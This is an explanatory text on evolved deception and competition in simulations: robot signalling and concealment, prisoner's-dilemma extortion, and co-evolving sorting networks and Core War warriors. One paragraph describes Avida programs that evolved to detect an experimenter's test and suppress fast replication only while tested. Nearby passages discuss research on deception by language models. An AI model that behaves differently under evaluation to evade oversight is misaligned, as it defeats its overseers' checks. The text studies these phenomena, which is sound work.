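The team formed colonies of either ten clones or ten unrelated robots, and bred each new generation from either the best 20 per cent of individual robots or all the robots in the best 20 per cent of colonies. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times for 500 generations, with 100 colonies per run, and compared them with runs in which the lights were disabled.

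| Colony members | Selection among | Effect of lights on colony performance | Time spent signalling when at the poison, in runs where poison signalling evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Colonies | Improved | 82.3% |
| Clones | Individuals | Improved | 18.3% |
| Unrelated | Colonies | Improved | 24.0% |
| Unrelated | Individuals | Worsened | Not applicable |

In a colony of clones, a robot that guides others to food helps copies of its own genome. When selection acts on whole colonies, helping colony members improves a robot's chances of being selected, even if they are unrelated to it. Neither reason to help applies to unrelated robots selected individually, the only case in which the lights reduced performance.

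With clones and colony selection, robots in 12 of the 20 runs lit up near food and approached blue light. In the other eight they lit up near poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light. Robots that signalled at food scored higher on average (259.6 compared with 197.0), but no population switched to it during the last 200 generations. A robot that changed only its signal or only its response would no longer have matched the rest of its colony. In the other two treatments where lights helped, robots signalled less at poison, and four runs switched to signalling at food.

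In all 20 runs with unrelated robots under individual selection, the robots tended to light up far from the food. Yet in 17 of those runs, robots drove toward blue light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that the attraction evolved first. Early robots flashed at random, and because robots gathered at the food, most of the light came from there. Approaching blue light therefore helped a robot find food. Once this response was common, a robot could draw competitors away from the food by lighting up elsewhere. Consistent with this account, the attraction weakened over the last 200 generations.

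### Why the robots did not hide everything

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) tested the early part of this account in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*. They again used unrelated robots under individual selection, but in one experiment they made every robot flash at random half the time. After the second generation, blue light was consistently stronger near the food than elsewhere, and after the ninth, robots were attracted to the light. No robot could alter its flashing, so the light was purely a cue.

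To measure how much the light revealed, the team ranked the four quarters of a robot's view by how much blue each contained. If $p_q$ is the share of time that the food lay in the quarter ranked $q$, the information is

$$I=\frac{\ln 4-H}{\ln 4}\qquad\text{where}\qquad H=-\sum_{q=1}^{4}p_q\ln p_q$$

$I$ is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any quarter and 1 if the ranking always identifies the right one. If the food were in the bluest quarter 52 per cent of the time and in each of the others 16 per cent, $I$ would be 0.12.

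In a second experiment, the robots' use of the light could evolve. The information their lights conveyed peaked at 0.12 in generation 16, then fell sharply until about generation 46. By generation 52, robots were less likely to light up near food than near poison or elsewhere. At first they lit up half the time everywhere, but by the end they did so only about 13 per cent of the time near food.

But the information never fell to zero, and the robots remained slightly attracted to blue light through generation 500. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to weakening selection. A robot that lights up at the food loses points only if others respond. As fewer robots do so, blue light predicts food less reliably and the others respond to it less, so a robot that still lights up there loses fewer points. Eventually selection becomes too weak to remove these robots faster than mutation produces them.

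The evidence for this explanation is suggestive but not strong. Selection against lighting up near food was stronger when robots were more attracted to blue, but the average correlation was only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 runs. When the team reduced mutation and recombination a hundredfold after generation 250, robots lit up near food a third less often, as the explanation predicts, but the amount of information did not change. Better foragers had evolved, and more of them gathered at the food, which made up for the reduced flashing. Some of the remaining information therefore came from the crowd, which competing robots could not avoid forming.

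Weak selection also left the robots very different from one another. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent never lit up near food, while 11.2 per cent lit up for more than half their time there. About a third avoided blue light, and another third were more than twice as attracted to it as the average robot.

Some robots found another way to keep food to themselves. Lehman and colleagues report that these robots still lit up after finding food but drove behind it, where others could not see the light. This account comes from a personal communication and includes no figures for how common the behaviour was.

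### What the experimenters supplied

The experimenters provided the blue light, the camera that detected it and a genome that connected the two. They also created the conflict by limiting the space at the food and selecting robots individually, and they set relatedness by filling colonies with clones or unrelated robots. Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, recommends that descriptions of such experiments state what the fitness function rewards and how selection works. Here, changing only the selection rule turned a signal that helped unrelated robots into one that harmed them.

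The light's meaning and the response to it both evolved. Food signals and poison signals both emerged under identical rules, so the set-up did not determine the meaning in advance. Real robots with the evolved genomes behaved in the same way as the simulated ones, so the behaviour did not depend on the simulation.

Robots can also have common interests without common descent. The review *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* describes swarms whose members copy behaviour from one another while they operate. Robots in such swarms can come to help those they share information with, even when this lowers their own chances of survival, much as animals help relatives.

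### Three meanings of deception

Reports on the robots often use the word "deceive", as in National Geographic's *Robots evolve to deceive one another*. Whether the word is accurate depends on what deception requires.

In the weakest sense, a cue is deceptive if it misleads another agent. When Mitri and colleagues made robots flash at random, a robot that flashed in an empty corner could draw another away from food. Nothing had shaped the flash to mislead, and the light was helpful on average.

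A stronger sense of deception requires that a signal spread because it misleads. The Avida mimics meet this requirement, since they favoured the poisonous display only at poison levels where predators avoided it. The robots' lights far from the food probably meet it too. Birch (2019) defines deception as a sender's strategic exploitation of a receiver by triggering behaviour that benefits the receiver in a different type of situation. Approaching blue light was useful when most blue light came from the food, and robots that lit up elsewhere exploited that response. Lighting up less near food is better described as concealment, because it withholds information without giving a false signal.

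Programs can also send false signals to the experimenter. Lehman and colleagues describe an Avida study in which Charles Ofria tried to prevent programs from evolving to replicate faster. He tested each mutant in isolation and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The test always used the same inputs, and the programs evolved to recognise them and stop replicating. After Ofria varied the inputs, programs evolved to perform their speed-enhancing tasks only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test and could then replicate faster outside it.

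The robot and Avida experiments show that selection can produce misleading signals without any intent to deceive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adapts a relevant distinction from research on animals. A stick insect's camouflage misleads, but the insect cannot stop looking like a stick. A bluffing poker player acts on a belief about how an opponent will react, and would act differently if that belief changed. The robots' networks connect current sensor readings directly to the tracks and light, with only a fading trace of recent contact with food or poison, and contain nothing that could predict another robot's reaction. An Avida mimic just executes an instruction it inherited.

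This result also explains why a false signal can harm a receiver even when the sender has no intent to deceive. A predator that spares a mimic misses the same meal whether or not the mimic planned it. *Deception as Mimicry* defends a functional account in which intentional deception is a kind of mimicry. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) likewise leaves intent out of its definition, because researchers have not settled whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models.

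The distinction still matters for explaining and predicting behaviour. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) contrasts a model that repeats a misconception because its training made those words likely with one that chooses a falsehood for its expected effect on the listener. Both can produce the same sentence, but only the second should change its answer if the listener would no longer believe the falsehood. *Evolving Deception* (2026) infers intent from the written reflections of language models that bid deceptively, but those reflections are also outputs and do not by themselves show what produced the bids.

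## The repeated prisoner's dilemma: cooperation, cheating and extortion

The robots that lit up far from the food misled their competitors, but they were not cheating, because there was no cooperation to exploit. Researchers usually study cheating with a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 3 points, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing.

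A player earns more by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two players who each maximise their own payoff therefore get 1 each, although both could have had 3 by cooperating.

Repetition can change this, because players can respond to what happened before. Tit for tat, for example, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability $w$. Against tit for tat, a player who defects once and then returns to cooperating gets 5 in the first round and 0 in the second, instead of 3 in each. Defecting once is therefore worse than cooperating throughout if $3+3w>5$, which requires $w$ to be above two-thirds, or an average of more than three rounds. Permanent defection is easier to deter, as it is worse than cooperating throughout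 once $w$ is above one-half. As *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* recounts, tit for tat won both of the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, but it does badly when players make mistakes.

### Strategies that evolve longer memories

People wrote the programs in Axelrod's tournaments, but in 1991 the physicist Kristian Lindgren published a model in which strategies evolve. In *Simple Dynamics with Rich Implications*, Arthur writes that the number of players is fixed and every strategy plays every other. Strategies that score well replicate and those that score badly die out. Players occasionally make a move by mistake, and mutations can change a strategy's moves or lengthen its memory.

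Each strategy is a table that gives a move for every history it can remember. A strategy that remembers only the opponent's last move needs two entries, and one that remembers two full rounds needs sixteen. When a mutation lengthens the memory, it duplicates the table, so the strategy behaves as before. Later mutations can change one copy without changing the other.

Lindgren's populations went through long quiet periods that ended in sudden upheavals and large extinctions. The payoffs help to explain why. *Coevolutionary Neural Population Models* (2018) reuses his noisy game with 1 per cent of moves altered at random. At that error rate, the average payoffs per round in a very long game work out as follows:

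| Strategy | Score against its own kind | Constant defector's score against it |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Always cooperate | 2.99 | 4.94 |
| Tit for tat | 2.25 | 1.07 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.95 | 2.99 |
| Defect for two rounds after a defection, then cooperate | 2.91 | 2.32 |

Defectors easily take over a population of unconditional cooperators. Tit for tat can replace the defectors once it makes up about 1 per cent of the population, because its players do well with each other. But when one of two tit for tat players defects by mistake, they take turns defecting until another mistake either restores cooperation or leaves them both defecting. In the long run all four outcomes are equally common, so their average payoff is only 2.25. Unconditional cooperators would earn 2.96 in such a population, so they spread. Defectors can then invade again, and cooperation can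 collapse without any change in the rules.

Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. A mistake between two such players leads to one round of mutual defection, after which both cooperate again. But a constant defector can exploit this strategy every other round, and earns slightly more from it than two win-stay, lose-shift players earn from each other. A strategy that remembers two full rounds can remove this advantage by defecting twice before it cooperates again, so that a defector can exploit it only once every three rounds. Strategies of this type evolved in Lindgren's model and could dominate for long periods. Longer memory therefore spread because it let strategies forgive mistakes without rewarding defectors.

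Outcomes depend heavily on chance. In the neural-network version of the game in *Coevolutionary Neural Population Models*, runs that started with the same mix of strategies ended very differently.

Space can also change the outcome. Lindgren (1996), in *Evolutionary Dynamics in Game-Theoretic Models*, considers a game with a fixed number of rounds. Rational players defect in the last round because nothing follows it. Their moves in the second-to-last round therefore can't affect the last, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. When Lindgren added a spatial dimension, evolution usually didn't lead to constant defection. Players who mainly meet their neighbours can form clusters in which cooperators mostly benefit each other. However, Hauert (2002), in *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games*, found that space promotes cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma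 only within a small, if important, range of parameters.

### How one player can enforce an unfair split

Defectors take what they can in each round. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, described a more controlled form of exploitation. Their extortioner can enforce the relation

$$s_X-1=\chi\,(s_Y-1)$$

where $s_X$ is the extortioner's average score, $s_Y$ is the partner's, and $\chi$ is an extortion factor that the extortioner picks. Both players earn 1 from mutual defection, so the extortioner's gain above that level is always $\chi$ times the partner's.

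The extortioner needs to remember only the last round. For $\chi=3$, one strategy that works is:

| Last round | Extortioner's payoff $x$ | Partner's payoff $y$ | $(x-1)-3(y-1)$ | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | −4 | 22/26 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 0 | 5 | −13 | 13/26 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 5 | 0 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

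We can see why it works by counting each cooperative move by the extortioner as 1 and each defection as 0. After a round in which both players cooperated, the extortioner's next move is 22/26 on average, a change of −4/26. After a round in which only the partner cooperated, the change is 7/26. In every row, the expected change is the fourth column divided by 26. The changes over a whole game add up to the difference between the extortioner's first and last moves, which is at most 1. Over thousands of rounds, the average change is therefore close to zero, so the fourth column must also average close to zero, which gives the relation above.

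*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives a proof along these lines. Press and Dyson's original proof sets a determinant to zero, which is why all strategies that enforce a linear relation between the two scores are called zero-determinant strategies. Neither proof assumes anything about how the partner chooses, so the relation also holds when the partner has a longer memory or keeps switching strategies.

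### Why learning makes the partner worse off than its opponent

If the partner always defects, both players soon score only 1 per round. The partner can't do better than to always cooperate. The extortioner then cooperates in seven rounds out of eleven, and the partner scores 3 in those rounds and nothing in the rest, an average of about 1.91. The extortioner averages about 3.73.

Now suppose the partner learns by making small changes that raise its own score. Even if it starts out always defecting, raising its chance of cooperating after mutual defection from 0 to 1 per cent adds about 0.012 to its score and three times as much to the extortioner's. Press and Dyson simulated this process with $\chi=5$ and ten learners that differed in how easily they could change each part of their strategy. All ten reached the maximum score available to them, 1.59, while the extortioner earned 3.94. A much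 larger number of trials gave the same result, but Press and Dyson did not prove that learning always leads to this outcome.

Each step the learner takes raises its own score, so none of them is a mistake. It still ends up with the smaller share because it adapts to an extortioner whose strategy stays fixed. Press and Dyson remark that the extortioner can leave the strategy running unattended.

A partner that expects the extortioner to respond can also refuse to cooperate, which lowers both players' scores, in the hope of a fairer split. This resembles the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can reject it and leave both with nothing. But refusal can only work if the extortioner notices and is able to change. Even without such resistance, greed has a limit, because as $\chi$ grows, the partner's best score approaches 1 and the partner has less reason to cooperate.

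Experiments with people have given conflicting results. In an earlier laboratory study described in *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015), people cooperated only half as often with extortionate strategies as with generous ones, so generosity was more profitable. In the 2015 paper's own experiment, extortion did better. One suggested explanation is that participants in the earlier study had too few opportunities to learn. This would fit the theory, because an extortioner gets its full advantage only once its partner has learned its best reply.

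### What happens when extortioners meet each other

When both players are extortioners with $\chi=3$, each one's gain above 1 must be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. This happens because the strategy above never cooperates after mutual defection, so one such round ends cooperation for good.

This limits how far extortion can spread. Suppose a few of these extortioners enter a large population of unconditional cooperators. At first the extortioners earn 3.73 while the cooperators earn 3, so the extortioners' share grows. As they become common, they meet each other more often, and their share stops growing at four-ninths of the population, where both types earn about 2.52. As with hawks and doves, exploitation pays only while enough of the population can be exploited. Hilbe and colleagues found that such a mixture can also be invaded by tit for tat, constant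 defection or win-stay, lose-shift.

Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, show how a strategy can win every match against a rival and still disappear. They used a coercive zero-determinant strategy that holds any opponent's score to 2, and matched it with win-stay, lose-shift:

| Player | Score against coercive strategy | Score against win-stay, lose-shift |
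|---|---|---|
| Coercive strategy | 2 | 2.45 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2 | 3 |

The coercive player beats its opponent by 2.45 to 2. But coercive players also hold each other to 2, while win-stay, lose-shift players earn 3 from each other. Under the replicator equation, the coercive strategy dies out whatever its initial share. Simulations with 1,024 agents, each playing eight others at a time, followed nearly the same course.

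Mutation also undermines coercion. When strategies can't mutate, the coercive strategy beats one forgiving strategy from earlier work, because it earns 2.125 against forgiving players, who earn only 2.11 from each other. But when Adami and Hintze started populations with the coercive strategy and let its probabilities mutate, the populations evolved to use the forgiving one over about 500 generations. Coercion requires the four probabilities to match a formula, and most mutants no longer satisfy it.

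Cooperation doesn't necessarily take over when coercion fails. Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, found that populations could settle on either cooperation or defection, depending on the mutation rate, memory and how quickly players were replaced.

### Generous strategies

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, identified zero-determinant strategies that do spread. Let $R$ be the payoff for mutual cooperation, $g$ the generous player's score and $o$ the opponent's. A generous strategy enforces

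$$R-o=\chi\,(R-g)$$

with $\chi$ between 0 and 1. If $\chi$ is 0.6 and the generous player falls 1 point short of $R$, the opponent falls 0.6 short. A generous player therefore never outscores its opponent, but two generous players earn the full $R$ from each other.

Too much generosity would let defectors in. Stewart and Plotkin call a strategy robust if selection never favours its replacement, so that a single mutant takes over a population of $N$ players with a probability of at most $1/N$, as it would by luck alone. When selection is weak, a generous zero-determinant strategy is robust against every other strategy if

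$$\chi\geq\frac{N+1}{2N-1}$$

For 100 players, $\chi$ must be at least 0.508, and this minimum approaches one-half as the population grows. An opponent that breaks off cooperation must therefore lose at least about half as much as the generous player does.

Stewart and Plotkin then simulated 1,000 populations of 100 players, each starting with an extortionate strategy. When mutations were limited to zero-determinant strategies, the populations moved from extortion to generosity. In another set of simulations, mutants could use any strategy based only on the previous round. These populations spent more than 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as expected by chance, except when they were very small.

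Researchers agree less about which cooperative strategy does best. Hilbe and colleagues found that strategies like win-stay, lose-shift dominate in larger populations, whereas Stewart and Plotkin constructed a strategy that selection favours over win-stay, lose-shift. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that performed well in all of them. The case against extortion is stronger than the case for any particular alternative because it rests on how poorly extortioners score against each other.

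### Small populations and populations that evolve slowly

Extortion does better in very small populations. With two players, a strategy spreads if it outscores its rival, even if both score poorly. In a larger population, it also has to compete with players who score well against each other. Hilbe and colleagues calculate that win-stay, lose-shift outscores an extortioner in direct competition in populations larger than $1+\chi$, which means more than four players when $\chi=3$. When any strategy with a one-round memory could arise, selection stopped favouring extortion at about ten players under their settings.

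Extortioners can still help start cooperation in larger populations. Among constant defectors, they score exactly the same as the defectors, so they can become common by chance. Win-stay, lose-shift does poorly against defectors but can replace extortioners, so a population can escape universal defection once extortioners have become common. Tit for tat can also help start cooperation in this way.

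Extortion fares differently when the two sides belong to separate populations, such as hosts and the microbes living inside them. Extortionate hosts then play only against microbes, so they never lose out by playing one another. Hilbe and colleagues simulated this case, varying how quickly each side evolved. When both evolved at similar rates, neither could extort the other. When the microbes evolved faster, they did better at first because they adjusted quickly to their hosts. Later the hosts evolved extortion, to which the microbes' best response was to cooperate, and the hosts ended up with more than 90 per cent of the surplus on average.

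Biologists call this kind of advantage the Red King effect. The fast-evolving microbes correspond to Press and Dyson's learner, and the hosts correspond to the player who stays fixed. Slow change also matters because hosts that adapted quickly would have an incentive to stop cooperating altogether once the microbes cooperated unconditionally. If they did, the microbes would stop cooperating too.

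Extortion can therefore persist whether the other side learns or evolves, as long as that side adapts faster than the extortioners and the extortioners seldom meet each other. In a single large population, extortioners meet each other more often as they spread.

### Strategies found by reinforcement learning

Some strategies with longer memories can both do well in individual matches and spread through a population. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* used learning agents to search beyond the strategies that people had already analysed, and found one called memory-two bilateral reciprocity, which bases its moves on the last two rounds. It outperformed a wide range of opponents in pairwise play while earning high payoffs. When the researchers introduced it into evolving populations, it became dominant and increased cooperation, whether or not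 players differed in how many neighbours they had.

That study used reinforcement learning to discover a strategy, then tested what happened in a population where others could adopt it. The result is therefore more informative than a win against one fixed opponent. It also shows that training learners in a social dilemma does not necessarily lead to extortion.

*Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* describes a supercomputer search of strategies that remember three rounds. The search found "friendly rivals", which cooperate fully with their own kind but never let an opponent come out ahead in the long run. One of them, CAPRI, continues mutual cooperation, accepts punishment after its own mistaken defection, punishes an opponent's defection once, takes opportunities to restore cooperation, and otherwise defects. Its designers report that it is robust in populations of any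 size and at any ratio of benefit to cost. Only a tiny fraction of the strategies they searched have these properties, so a population with short memories or few mutations might never evolve one.

### Recognition, relatives and choice of partner

Cooperation recurs where players meet repeatedly, and also where they can recognise their own kind, are related, or can choose their partners.

Recognition can help exploiters as well as cooperators. Adami and Hintze considered coercive players that carry a tag, cooperate with anyone who shares it and coerce everyone else. These players earn 3 from each other instead of 2, and they can displace constant defectors if they start as more than 20 per cent of the population. If the defectors also learn to recognise and cooperate with their own kind, that threshold rises to 69 per cent. Outsiders can also copy a tag to receive cooperation without returning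 it, and the original carriers then need a new one.

Players can recognise each other by their moves instead. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, tested 164 strategies in pairs, including some they had trained with evolutionary algorithms. The strategies that best resisted invasion used a "handshake", a pattern of moves that identifies a player's own kind. Some of the trained strategies evolved a handshake without being given one. The best invaders were those trained to maximise their total payoff.

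Selection can favour helping relatives even when nobody returns the help. According to Hamilton's rule, it favours help that lowers the giver's fitness by $c$ and raises the recipient's by $b$ if $rb>c$, where $r$ measures how much more likely than average the recipient is to carry the same genes. If $b$ is 3 and $c$ is 1, selection favours helping a relative when $r$ is above one-third. In the robot colonies made up of clones, $r$ was 1, the highest possible value.

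In 2011 Jeff Clune and colleagues used Avida to compare ways of choosing whom to help. Organisms could help close kin, those with very similar genomes, or those with a marker showing that they had the gene for helping. Selection always favoured the most accurate method available. But when all helpers had the same marker, the amount of help did not increase, because organisms couldn't tell generous helpers from stingy ones. Help rose stably only when a mutation that changed how much an organism gave also changed its marker.

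*Suicidal selection* examined a more drastic form of help in Avida, in which single-celled organisms die to benefit their kin. Each treatment had 30 runs of about 2,000 generations. This sacrifice can evolve solely because it benefits relatives, but whether it does depends on how similar two organisms must be to count as kin. If the definition is too broad, cheaters without the gene for self-sacrifice also benefit, and if it is too narrow, it excludes mutants that carry the gene and mutants with other useful traits.

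Partner choice works differently, because it lets the victim leave. In Press and Dyson's game, the most that a partner can earn from an extortioner is

$$\frac{12+3\chi}{2+3\chi}$$

If the partner could earn 2.5 elsewhere, it would have no reason to stay once $\chi$ rose above about 1.56. If it could always find another steady cooperator and earn 3, any extortion would drive it away. Leaving doesn't help, however, if every available partner uses the same strategy. Refusing partners too readily can also end cooperation, and simulated populations in which agents can turn partners down sometimes end with every agent isolated.

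## Sorting networks and Core War: arms races between programs

Unlike two players in a prisoner's dilemma, who can both do well by cooperating, a program and a test that scores by making it fail can gain only at each other's expense. Researchers have used such contests to breed better programs, hoping that each side's improvements would force the other to improve.

### Tests that evolve

A sorting network puts numbers in order through a fixed sequence of comparisons, each of which swaps the numbers in two positions if they are in the wrong order. In 1962, Bose and Nelson described a network that sorts 16 numbers with 65 comparisons and conjectured that no network could use fewer. Others then found networks with 63, 62 and, in 1969, 60 comparisons.

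Hillis (1990), in *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, tried to evolve a short sorting network. He placed 65,536 networks on a grid, each with 60 to 120 comparisons. The first 32 comparisons in each network followed a pattern found in most of the shortest known networks, and the rest were random. In each generation, the computer tested every network on a random sample of inputs, kept the better half, and mated networks close together on the grid. The best network had 65 comparisons.

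Hillis saw two problems. Once a reasonably good network had spread, almost any further change made it worse. Most of the tests were also so easy that they couldn't distinguish good networks from slightly better ones.

Random tests can miss a flaw in a sorting network. Suppose a network for three numbers compares positions 1 and 2, then positions 2 and 3, and stops. A network that can sort every sequence of 0s and 1s can sort anything, so eight inputs are enough to test this one. It sorts seven of them and fails only on 110, which it turns into 101. A test using one of the eight at random will therefore miss the flaw seven times out of eight.

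Hillis therefore added a second population of test sets, each containing 10 to 20 inputs. A set earned a point for every input that the network in the same grid cell failed to sort. He called these sets parasites, although they took no code or resources from the networks. Whenever an imperfect network became common, tests that exposed its flaw spread too, so the network lost its advantage. This frequency dependence kept the population from settling on one mediocre design. Evolving the tests also saved computing time, because a few tests that targeted the networks' flaws were enough to score a network.

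With evolving tests, the best network had 61 comparisons, compared with 65 without them and 60 in the best network then known. Hillis reports that runs with evolving tests were consistently better and faster, but he does not say how many there were. He also tried varying the tests over time or across the grid without letting them evolve, but gives no results. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement required tests that adapted to the networks, since varied tests alone might have produced some of it.

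### Winning without improving

Competitors in such a race only have to beat their present opponents, so they can keep winning without getting better. Suppose strategy B wins 80 per cent of its games against A, C wins 80 per cent against B, and A wins 80 per cent against C. If each generation adopts whichever of the three does best against the last champion, the champions will be A, B, C, A, B and so on. Their win rates against earlier champions are:

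| Champion | Against generation 1 (A) | Against generation 2 (B) | Against generation 3 (C) | Against generation 4 (A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 2 (B) | 80% | | | |
| Generation 3 (C) | 20% | 80% | | |
| Generation 4 (A) | 50% | 20% | 80% | |
| Generation 5 (B) | 80% | 50% | 20% | 80% |

The champions are cycling through strategies. Each one beats its predecessor by the same wide margin, so those wins alone would look like steady progress. But each champion from generation 3 onward loses badly to the champion of two generations before, and generation 4 returns to the strategy of generation 1. If the champions were improving, every figure in the table would be above 50 per cent.

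Scoring strategies against past opponents can also change which one wins. Suppose a fourth strategy, D, wins 60 per cent of its games against each of the other three. If strategies are scored only against the last champion, D is never chosen, because one of the others always beats that champion 80 per cent of the time. If they are scored on their average against A, B and C, those three each get 50 per cent and D gets 60. *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution* (2026) proposes a related safeguard for AI agents on the web, in which each strategy is scored against every member of the opposing population.

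A program that beats all past opponents can still lose to new ones. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) distinguishes local progress (against current opponents), historical progress (against past ones) and global progress (against all possible ones). *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, by Miconi and Channon, describes an experiment by Nolfi and Floreano in which individuals that evolved against past champions became better at beating their own ancestors' opponents. Yet they sometimes lost to individuals that had evolved without facing past champions.

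*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* compared four methods for evolving simulated predator and prey robots, with ten runs of each. Three methods drew opponents from an archive of past robots and made progress overall, but with periods of decline. The fourth, which had no archive, kept 80 predators and 80 prey, trained copies of ten robots against ten opponents for 20 generations, and tested the copies against all 80 opponents. A copy replaced an existing robot only if it did better in this wider test. This was the only method that improved consistently, and in the final comparison its predators scored 0.57 on average, against 0.28 for those from the simplest archive method. Even so, a prey robot could exploit one of its best predators by moving back and forth, which left the predator spinning harmlessly on the spot.

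An alternating lead does not prove general improvement either. In *PopuLoRA* (2026), some language models set reasoning problems and others try to solve them. The problems repeatedly become too hard for the solvers, who then catch up. This alternation indicates both sides are still adapting, but it could also occur if they were rediscovering old strategies. *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators* (2026) notes that a score against current rivals cannot establish progress by itself, and so defines progress by a separate reference measure.

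### When one side wins everything

A race can also stop because one side becomes too strong. If every parasite beats every host, all the parasites have the same score and so do all the hosts. Selection then has no differences to act on, and both populations drift. Researchers call this disengagement.

*Caring versus Sharing* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2003) demonstrated disengagement, in which contests stop distinguishing better competitors from worse ones, using a population of 25 hosts and another of 25 parasites. Each host or parasite was a string of 100 bits, all initially 0, and played five random opponents per generation. The string with more 1s won. Parasites had an advantage because their mutations produced a 1 three-quarters of the time, compared with half the time for hosts. In a typical run, the populations disengaged around generation 150 for 25 generations, and again from generation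 250 to 500. Both then lost abilities they had evolved, as hosts fell back to about 50 ones and parasites to about 75, the levels that mutation alone would produce.

Sorting has a similar imbalance, since it is easier at first to find a list that is hard to sort than a network that can sort it. Cartlidge and Bullock's remedy was to stop rewarding parasites for winning as often as possible. If $x$ is a parasite's number of wins divided by that of the most successful parasite, its fitness is

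$$f=\frac{2x}{\lambda}-\frac{x^2}{\lambda^2}$$

With $\lambda=1$, the parasite with the most wins is the fittest. With $\lambda=0.75$, that parasite has a fitness of 0.89, and one that wins three-quarters as often has a fitness of 1. Parasites that sometimes lose are useful because they separate better hosts from worse ones.

When Cartlidge and Bullock repeated the run and changed $\lambda$ to 0.75 at generation 250, the second disengagement did not happen. When they used the lower value from the start, the populations stayed engaged throughout and both reached a consistently high level. However, populations with milder parasites tended to stay engaged but stop short of the best solution. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) applied the same idea to sorting networks, and its results suggest that it can help there too.

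Hillis's grid may also have protected his populations from disengagement. *Substitution of the Fittest* (Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge, 2021) reports that contests between neighbours have succeeded where contests across a whole population failed, possibly because they preserve a wider variety of challenges. However, the grid cannot explain Hillis's improvement from 65 comparisons to 61, because he used it to get both results.

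### Core War and a growing list of opponents

Core War dates from 1984, and Rasmussen used its language for his self-replicating programs. Players write programs called warriors, which a simulator loads into a circular memory of typically 8,000 cells. The simulator runs one instruction from each warrior in turn. Any warrior can overwrite any cell, including another warrior's code, which Ray's rules for Tierra prevented. An instruction called DAT ends the process that executes it, so a warrior can attack by writing DAT where its opponent is about to run.

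Some warriors scatter DAT instructions across memory, some copy themselves to many places, and some search for the opponent before striking. A warrior can also split into several processes, and it stays alive until the last of them ends.

In *Digital Red Queen* (2026), Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues at MIT and Sakana AI used a language model to help evolve warriors. They started with a single warrior and searched for a second one that defeats it. In each later round, they searched for a warrior that does well in a battle against all the previous champions at once. They added each new champion to the list and left the older ones unchanged.

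A battle lasts up to 80,000 steps. In a battle of $N$ warriors, the simulator awards $N$ points at a steady rate over the full battle, split equally among the warriors still alive. In a duel that both survive, each gets 1 point. If one dies a quarter of the way through, it gets 0.25 and the survivor gets 1.75. Warriors therefore gain by surviving and by killing their opponents early.

GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, writes the new variants. It is given a manual for the game's language and the code of an existing warrior, and is told to change the code in ways that might improve the warrior's performance. It isn't given battle results, and the simulator does the selecting. Random changes could in principle also produce variants, but most of the resulting programs wouldn't work. In preliminary tests, larger models didn't significantly improve the results.

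Within each round, the search uses an algorithm called MAP-Elites to keep an archive of varied warriors. The archive is a grid with one axis for how many processes a warrior starts and another for how much memory it uses. Each cell holds only the best warrior with that behaviour, and a new warrior competes only with the one already in its cell. An unusual but weak warrior can therefore survive long enough to give rise to a strong one. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the grid with a single cell, the search found weaker warriors, especially in later rounds.

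### From specialists to generalists

Kumar and colleagues first ran a single round against each of 294 warriors written by people:

| Warriors | Result against the 294 human-written warriors |
|---|---|
| One written by the model without evolution, on average | Beat 1.7% |
| Best-of-eight sampling without evolution, results combined | Beat 22.1% |
| All the evolved warriors, results combined | Beat 89.1%, beat or tied with 96.3% |
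| One evolved warrior, on average | Beat or tied with 27.9% |

The 96.3 per cent figure means that for nearly every human-written warrior, at least one evolved warrior could match it. A typical evolved warrior could handle its training opponent but lost to most others.

The team then ran the method for many rounds, starting from 96 different human-written warriors, and tested the champions against 317 human-written ones. On average, champions from later rounds beat or tied with more of these opponents. One warrior, which the team picked out as an example, beat 80 per cent of them and tied with a further 4 per cent. Because the human-written opponents stayed the same, these results are much better evidence of general improvement than wins over earlier champions would be.

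Kumar and colleagues counted every cycle of three champions that beat each other in a circle, like A, B and C in the example above. When each round tested warriors against up to ten previous champions instead of only the last one, the number of cycles fell by 77 per cent.

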